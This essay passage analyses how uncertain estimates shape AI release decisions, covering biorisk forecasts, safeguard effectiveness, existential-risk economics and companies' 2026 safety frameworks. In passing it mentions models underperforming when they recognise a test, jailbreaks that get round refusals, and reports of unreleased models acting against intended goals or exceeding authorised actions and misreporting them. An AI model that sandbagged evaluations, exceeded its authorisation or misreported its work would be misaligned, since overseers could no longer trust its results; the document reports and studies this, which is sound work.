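In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates forecast the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers.

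The death threshold for this event is ten times that of Righetti's, but this event also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups.

The answers behind the medians varied widely. In the survey, estimates of how many science graduates would try to cause an epidemic ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million, a 10,000-fold difference. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question.

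Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on the same test. Anterola and colleagues put the expert baseline at about 22%.

When the institute surveyed 77 forecasters for the Active Site trial, several months after o3 passed the test, their median forecast was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that experts' earlier answers would suggest. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, and some may not have known about o3. People may also overestimate how much a test result would change their minds.

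The trial gives a reason to doubt the 1.5% forecast, because models from mid-2025 that did well on the virology test gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. An analyst who relies on the test would forecast 1.5%, while one who relies on the trial would stay near 0.3%. This fivefold difference comes from the choice of evidence and would exist even if neither analyst made an estimation error.

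### The benefit that would justify release

Suppose a developer is considering releasing a model without safeguards. The model passes both of Righetti's thresholds, and no rival offers anything similar. On Righetti's median figures, release adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1.3 million people. That is an expected 12,000 deaths a year, or $105 billion at $8.75 million per life, so release breaks even if its yearly benefits are worth that much.

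The institute's survey allows the same calculation with safeguards. The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and it fell to 0.4% with two safeguards added. AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. Major economies would also require synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders.

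The measures cut the added risk above the 0.3% baseline from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a reduction of 89.5%. If they reduce the harm in Righetti's model by the same proportion, $11 billion a year remains.

The table gives the annual benefit, in billions of dollars, at which release breaks even when the true added probability, deaths per epidemic, or both differ from the estimates.

| True value compared with the estimate | No safeguards, one is wrong | No safeguards, both are wrong | Safeguards, one is wrong | Safeguards, both are wrong |
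|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times lower | 10.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 times lower | 35 | 12 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 times lower | 53 | 26 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| As estimated | 105 | 105 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 times higher | 210 | 420 | 22 | 44 |
| 3 times higher | 315 | 945 | 33 | 99 |
| 10 times higher | 1,050 | 10,500 | 111 | 1,105 |

Now suppose the release would bring $20 billion a year of benefit, with or without safeguards. Without safeguards, the developer should not release the model. That decision is fairly robust because it would change only if the harm were less than a fifth of the estimate, which would require a large error, such as a tenfold overestimate of one input or threefold overestimates of both. With safeguards, the developer should release the model, but harm more than 1.8 times the estimate would reverse that decision, so a twofold underestimate of either input is enough.

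Using means instead of medians would also flip the answer. If the added harm is $435 billion without safeguards, it is $46 billion with them. Cutting off the worst outcomes as described above would reduce the $46 billion to $29 billion, which is still more than the benefit.

### How effective the safeguards have to be

The result is very sensitive to small changes in how well safeguards work, because it depends on the share of harm that gets through. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm let through twice as much as safeguards that prevent 95%.

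| Share of added harm prevented | Harm left, using medians | Harm left, using means |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105 billion | $435 billion |
| 50% | $53 billion | $218 billion |
| 80% | $21 billion | $87 billion |
| 89.5% (from the survey) | $11 billion | $46 billion |
| 95% | $5.3 billion | $22 billion |
| 99% | $1.1 billion | $4.4 billion |

The safeguards have to prevent 81% of the harm to justify a release worth $20 billion if the calculation uses medians, and just over 95% if it uses means. The survey's figure is between the two.

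That figure is also less reliable than it looks because it depends on a small difference between two medians, 0.4% and 0.3%. If the median with safeguards had been 0.5%, the remaining harm would double to $22 billion and the decision would reverse.

The comparison also uses a baseline from a world without mandatory DNA screening. Screening would presumably stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline with screening might be 0.2% instead of 0.3%. AI would then add 0.2 percentage points, which again doubles the remaining harm. An analyst would need a forecast for a world with screening but without the AI capability.

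A developer controls only some of these measures. It can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it, but it can't pass a law about DNA orders. If its own safeguards prevented 60% of the harm and no such law existed, $42 billion would remain. A developer that publishes its model's weights also can't rely on the survey's estimate, which assumes that companies keep them private.

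Limiting access to vetted users helps less than it might seem to. Biology PhDs account for about 12% of the added risk in Righetti's model, or $13 billion a year, because each is far more likely than someone in the other groups to be both able and willing to cause an epidemic. They also have the best legitimate reasons to ask for access. Identity checks alone would let most of them through, so a programme for researchers would still need monitoring.

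### Whether the evidence supports a numerical limit

Anterola and colleagues compared their cyber estimates with a limit of $1 billion a year, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to set a numerical limit. Cyber analysts can check their estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage against records of real attacks. Nobody can do this for biology, because there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks. Experts can consider their estimates more carefully and give ranges, but they still have to rely on judgement.

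In cyber, a model can attempt an entire simulated attack, but no single biological test covers the whole process, is still hard enough to tell new models apart, and has support from several organisations. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people come closest. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test.

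The structure of a biological risk model is uncertain too. Multiplying the chances of passing each stage works if there is only one way through each stage. If attackers have three independent ways past an obstacle and each works 10% of the time, they get past it 27% of the time. A model that includes only one of those ways underestimates their chance of success by a factor of 2.7.

Anterola and colleagues describe the kind of limit they would accept once the evidence exists, but they do not set one. Experts would give ranges for how much AI raises the chance of success at the stages that now stop most attackers, and a computer simulation would combine those ranges. Stronger safeguards would be required if the 90th percentile of the simulated increases exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling.

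A rule of that form depends heavily on how uncertain the experts say they are. If the increase has a lognormal error factor of 2, a median increase of 17% is enough to trigger it. With an error factor of 3, the rule would trigger even if the median expert thought AI made no difference. Overconfident experts would make the same model look safe. Anterola and colleagues would also require a statistically significant increase, which should prevent some false alarms but wouldn't correct for ranges that are too narrow.

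A limit expressed as a ratio also doesn't avoid the need to estimate deaths. Doubling the chance of success adds 2,000 deaths a year on Righetti's baseline of 2,000, but only 20 if the true baseline is 20. Anyone who decides that a doubling is too much has therefore made a judgement about the baseline, even if they don't state it.

Righetti argues for explicit estimates largely because a company can't judge how worried to be from test results without assumptions about attackers and epidemics. When those assumptions are numbers, other people can see which ones they disagree with and how the disagreement affects the estimate. Righetti doesn't claim that the numbers are precise, recommends using them alongside qualitative evidence, and leaves the release decision to others.

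Anterola and colleagues are right about a limit that a regulator would enforce. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so a company and a regulator could both make reasonable assumptions and reach estimates on opposite sides of almost any limit. But Righetti's estimate is good enough for some decisions. Suppose the developer has decided to release the model and is considering safeguards that cost $1 billion a year and prevent 89.5% of the harm. The safeguards would prevent $94 billion of harm a year by Righetti's estimate, so they are worthwhile unless that estimate is more than 94 times too high. Even if the developer thought there was a 2% chance that the estimate was right and a 98% chance that the model added no risk, the safeguards would prevent $1.9 billion of expected harm a year, nearly twice their cost.

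## Existential risk: when values matter as much as probabilities

Some groups of forecasters give estimates of existential risk that differ by more than a factor of 100, and there is no track record to show which group is better calibrated. People also disagree about how large the harm would be, which is partly a question of values.

If AI killed all 8 billion people alive, the harm would be $24 quadrillion at the global value of $3 million per life that Righetti mentions, or $80 quadrillion at the US value of roughly $10 million. Neither total includes the loss of future generations, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out may well be the greatest loss of all. For a release that brings $5 billion a year of benefit, the break-even probability of extinction is about 1 in 5 million a year on the first valuation and 1 in 16 million on the second. If counting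 future generations made extinction 100 times worse than the first figure, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 500 million a year.

No one can distinguish such probabilities with a survey. Two detailed analyses instead address the larger decision of whether and when to use AI powerful enough to transform the economy, which could also bring enormous benefits.

### Growth against extinction

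Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a share g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

so the highest acceptable yearly risk is g / v. Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk would be 1.7% a year.

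As people get richer, v rises and the acceptable risk falls. The speed depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, while if γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows.

The table shows how long society should use the AI and the total risk of extinction it should accept. Jones gives the results for 1% and 2%, and the first row applies the same formula to 0.2%.

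| Yearly risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 440 years, 59% total risk | 20 years, 4% | 10 years, 2% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 2% | Don't start | Don't start | Don't start |

Society starts using the AI only if the yearly risk is below 1.7%, whatever the curvature γ, so a twofold error in the yearly risk can reverse the decision. Below that threshold, the total risk depends much more on γ than on the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the total from 33% to 4%. When γ is 2, a fivefold fall in the yearly risk leaves the total almost unchanged, because society uses the AI for longer.

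People who agree about the probability can also disagree about how much risk to accept because their incomes differ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a risk of up to 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 0.8%.

### A single gamble, and longer lives

In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble. Everyone may die when society adopts it, but if they survive, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. The gamble is worthwhile if its risk is below

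acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

where welfare is the discounted total for everyone alive, now and later. Jones also considers a singularity, an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and a version in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
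|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If forecasts of the one-time risk range from 1% to 10%, the choice of forecast changes the decision only in the four cases where γ is 2 or 3 and AI doesn't lengthen lives. In the other eight, the gamble is worthwhile at both 1% and 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds, using a separate model, that the decision depends crucially on curvature. In that model, a planner should tolerate much extinction risk only if well-being has no upper limit.

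Infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% because, with γ at 2, average well-being in the United States is already six sevenths of the ceiling. Infinite consumption can add at most the last seventh. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which leaves one fourteenth, or about 7.1%.

The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. In Jones's model, deaths and discounting together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5% and raises total welfare by a third, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% existential risk.

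Longer lives also reverse the effect of discounting. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more future people get the longer lives. Part of that rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. But in a simpler case with a constant number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a 50% risk.

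Most of these results therefore reverse when the assumed medical benefit changes, and surveys of AI risk don't measure that benefit. Jones compares AI with a world in which the death rate never falls. If other research would halve the death rate within a few decades, much of the benefit would come without the risk from AI, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards the lower figures.

### How long to wait

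Jones's models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities, counting only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeded, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

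Waiting allows more safety work, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk of launching today, m₀ the current death rate (1/40), m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400) and ρ the yearly discount rate. If safety work removes a share s of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − s), and the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom's tables include the following results.

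| Risk removed per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 29 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
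| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years |

A tenfold error in the initial risk, from 5% to 50%, matters most when safety work removes about 10% of the risk each year. At that rate, it is best to launch immediately if the initial risk is 5%, but to wait more than nine years if it is 50%. When safety progress is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worthwhile at either risk, unless the future is discounted. When progress is very fast, a wait of less than two years is best at either risk. An error in the rate of progress can matter just as much. At an initial risk of 50%, the best delay without discounting is zero if safety work removes 1% of the risk each year and 9.4 years if it removes 10%.

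These waits are less cautious than they can sound. After 9.4 years, the launch goes ahead with the risk at 18.6%, down from 50%, because existing people would lose more life than they gained from waiting longer.

Discounting has the largest effect when safety work makes no progress. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years that people would have without a launch are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%, so at a 50% risk the best choice changes from launching now to never launching. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 72%, and launching now would again be the best choice.

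Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. In one scenario, such a system exists now, and safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. A tenfold error in the estimate of initial risk therefore changes the best pause by only about a year, but this result depends on a burst of progress that nobody has yet measured.

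Counting only existing people may matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose the initial risk is 5% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Society should launch now if extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, but wait if the loss of future generations makes it more than about five times as bad. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the view that only existing people count as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view.

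Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but only the first could end human history. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first worse and would therefore accept less risk.

### When a tiny estimate is too good to be true

The break-even probabilities at the start of this section were far below one in a million. A developer might try to show that its release is safer still. Ord and colleagues argue that a probability that small is rarely credible, because the argument behind it may be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

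P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a million and the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the developer's limit were 10 in a million, the report would appear to leave a tenfold margin, but the true probability would be over the limit.

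The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), which is usually the hardest term to estimate.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Times the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million | 101 |

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They divide flaws into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead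 of the predicted 4 to 8.

Physicists made a similar mistake about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They used an argument with about 30 steps to put the yearly risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The collider still appeared safe even though the argument was flawed, which is a reason not to assume that P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, is large.

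Calculations about AI contain errors too. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. The code behind its table of best pauses had a mistake, and the corrected code gives different answers for some inputs. For an initial risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a delay of 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

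A flaw in the argument behind an estimate could mean that the risk is either lower or higher than estimated. Ord and colleagues argue that if the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Possible flaws matter less when the estimate is larger. If the estimate is 10% and the chance of a flaw is 1%, the overall probability is between 9.9% and 10.9%, whatever the risk is if the argument is flawed.

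Forecasts of AI catastrophe are mostly between those extremes. Suppose the sceptics' median of 0.12% came from an argument with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if the argument was wrong. The overall probability would then be about 0.6%, five times as high. But a forecaster who says 0.12% may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case this correction would count the same doubt twice. The correction works best on a figure from a model or a safety argument, such as a developer's claim that a release adds almost no risk because the AI lacks a particular capability.

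A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Two arguments that rely on the same capability tests are not independent. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the overall probability in the example falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on existential risk forecasts. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable class of events. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a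 comparable theory of how AI develops or escapes control. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster would have to support with a track record.

Track records are weak evidence of how accurately someone forecasts rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, they calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. A forecaster who underestimates the probability of a rare event, however, receives a huge penalty if it happens, so someone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose the higher figure.

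They also argue that a government must be able to justify its use of power to people who disagree. If it restricts open models because of a probability that nobody can explain, the companies and users burdened by the restriction have good reason to object. They recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This is a strong argument against basing an expensive restriction on the median of a survey. It is weaker against a developer that uses forecasts to make decisions about its own model, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies. It also doesn't show that the risk is low, because the same lack of evidence makes both 10% and 0.01% hard to justify.

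A government that ignores the forecasts still makes a judgement about extinction risk when it decides whether to fund safety work. Suppose a safety programme costs $24 billion and would remove 1% of the risk of extinction. If extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, the programme is worthwhile when that risk is above 0.01%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about risk when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk.

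Comparing policies at both 0.3% and 3%, as Karger advises, shows which ones depend on the disputed probability. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would halve the risk but give up $120 trillion of benefits. It would break even at a risk of 1%, so it is worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.3%. The safety programme is worthwhile at both figures, since its benefits are at least 30 times its cost. A commenter on the essay suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. That matters because a policy chosen only for doing some good at negligible risk might do very little at 3%.

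The comparison still needs an estimate of how much each policy would reduce the risk, which a forecast of extinction doesn't provide. Another commenter contrasted AI with asteroids, whose danger exists whether or not anyone acts. AI companies work on controlling their systems partly because customers want reliable products, so the risk without any effort to reduce it is hard to estimate. If the safety programme mostly paid for work that companies would do anyway, it might remove 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%. Its break-even risk would then be 1%, the same as the ban's.

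The case for spending more on safety holds over a wide range of probabilities and values. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American at the usual value of a life. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. If the risk were ten times lower, the same calculation would justify about 0.5% of GDP. Neither figure gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn that counting all future generations would imply extreme sacrifices that a democratic government couldn't demand of its citizens. Growiec and Prettner find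 that reducing the risk is worth a lot even when well-being has no upper limit and the planner would be willing to take the risk. A tenfold error in the probability changes how much to spend, but the right amount would be close to zero only if the error were much larger or safety work were very ineffective.

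## How company and legal thresholds handle uncertain estimates

AI companies mostly decide on releases by applying rules they wrote in advance, such as requiring certain safeguards for a model with a certain hacking ability. With a rule in place, they don't have to make a new estimate of harm for every model. But the judgement behind the rule can be wrong, and so can the test used to apply it. The kind of rule affects whether an error is more likely to lead a company to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

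### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | Cause of a wrong release | Cause of a wrong restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Act when tests show a capability | Tests miss the capability | The capability is real but leads to little harm |
| Act when tests can't rule out a capability | Tests seem to rule it out but are flawed | Tests are too weak to clear a safe model |
| Act when estimated risk exceeds a limit | The estimate is too low | The estimate is too high |
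| Act when estimated risk comes within a safety margin of the limit | The estimate is too low by more than the margin | The true risk is acceptable, but the estimate isn't far enough below the limit |

The first two rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose a dangerous model would complete a simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, a safe model never would, and a developer has time for ten attempts. Under the first rule, the developer restricts the model if any attempt succeeds. A dangerous model would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time and be released. Under the second rule, the developer restricts the model unless the tests rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence. Ten failed attempts aren't enough to do that, so the developer restricts every model, including the safe ones.

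The two rules agree after 29 attempts. A dangerous model fails all 29 only 4.7% of the time, so 29 failures satisfy both rules, and a single success triggers both. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a model is new and testing has just begun. More attempts are less useful if the testers can't bring out what the model can do. If poor tools halve the dangerous model's success rate to 5%, then 23% of the time it fails all 29 attempts and the developer releases it under either rule.

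A limit on estimated risk is equally vulnerable to overestimates and underestimates. If the limit is $100 million a year and true harm has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the estimate, a model with estimated harm of $50 million has a 15% chance of exceeding the limit, and a model estimated at $200 million has the same chance of being under it. A threefold safety margin lowers the highest acceptable estimate to $33 million, where a model has only a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. But with that margin, the developer also restricts the $50 million model, which has an 85% chance of being under the limit.

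The margin works this well only if the stated error factor is right. If the experts' 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, that 5% chance becomes 25%, and the margin would have to be about 15 to bring it back to 5%.

The cost of a mistaken restriction depends on what the rule requires. Suppose releasing a model would bring $5 billion a year in benefits, but there is a 10% chance that it has an ability that would cause $4 billion a year in harm. The expected harm is $400 million a year, much less than the benefit, so withholding the model would be a mistake. Safeguards that cost $200 million and prevent the harm would be worthwhile, even though there is a 90% chance that they are unnecessary. A developer can therefore reasonably add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability, but require stronger evidence before withholding a model.

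### What the current texts require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous cyber ability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets newer laws in California and the European Union. Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the cyber threshold from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated September 2025, and the definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, the California law from which they took their $1 billion limit.

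| Text | What it covers | Size of harm | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | A model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No figure | No figure |
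| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | |
| SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe from a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | No figure |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, because it refers to expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. But it gives no number, so we can't tell whether an estimate is twice the limit or a tenth of it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on what happens as a result. If a model could automate attacks that few criminals would bother to attempt, OpenAI would have to act, but Google DeepMind might not.

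SB 53 has the opposite gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk gives a precise size for the incident but no probability. A $1 billion incident has an expected loss of $100 million a year if its yearly chance is one in ten, and $100,000 a year if its chance is one in 10,000. Getting the probability wrong by that factor of 1,000 could change whether the risk is "material", but the law gives no figure for deciding this. The definition determines which risks a company's safety framework has to address, not when the company must withhold a model.

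"Catastrophic risk" has different meanings in Anthropic's policy and in SB 53. Anthropic uses the term in its policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. SB 53's threshold is much lower, and Anthropic addresses it in separate documents.

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is, in numbers or in words, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything it can do, and people who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

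OpenAI's policy on capabilities that nobody can rule out is an example of such a margin. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold even without direct evidence that they had reached it. This kind of margin is very wide when the company has run few tests and narrows as testing continues. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which partly addresses the problem of poor tools.

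OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable. It estimates the likelihood and severity of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks mostly by placing models in tiers that describe their abilities. The tiers show what the company is worried about, but they don't give the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards, which largely determined the result in the biological example.

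Anthropic's policy once described the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible threshold, but didn't set its exact level. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4 doesn't restore it. The remaining thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. For each, the policy calls for a "strong argument" from developers that the AI won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the cannot-rule-out rule does, but people can easily disagree about what counts as "strong".

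Anthropic also recommends the strong argument to the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow that recommendation alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment because the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. The chief executive and a designated safety officer now decide whether to proceed, after a Risk Report that weighs the risks against the benefits. Under the original policy, one wrong judgement about a threshold could cause an unnecessary pause or prevent a necessary one. The current policy makes a single error less decisive but makes the company's decisions harder to predict.

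### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but found that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. An error about whether the model had crossed the threshold therefore mattered less.

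In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking ability. Its policy had no cyber threshold, so none of its published thresholds required the restriction. Days earlier, in version 3.1 of the policy, the company had clarified that it was free to take precautions the policy didn't require. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added harm from public access came three months after the restriction, so it can't explain the decision. Anthropic later expanded the programme to more organisations.

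OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) is the clearest use of the cannot-rule-out rule. It announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The company gave no probability that Astra had reached Critical and no estimate of the harm if it had.

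OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. A false alarm at this stage would have caused some delay and extra security work, while wrongly judging Astra safe could have put other people's computer systems at risk. The company had tested Astra for only a few days, so it had good reason to choose the more cautious rule.

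OpenAI had acted on the same principle before. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity. The company had given a similar warning about biology in June 2025, a month before it released a model that it rated High for that risk. Two cases aren't enough to measure how often such warnings are false alarms, and a company that rates its own models can make a warning look right by rating cautiously.

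The two leading companies then reached different conclusions about whether to slow down. On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report and maintained that the safeguards it described made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause in some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, meaning they acted against their intended goals. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The companies were assessing different models, so the disagreement doesn't show that either was wrong. But both relied on judgements about their own safeguards that outsiders could only partly check.

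In late September OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from scientists about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, so it wouldn't catch these problems with how a model tends to behave. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

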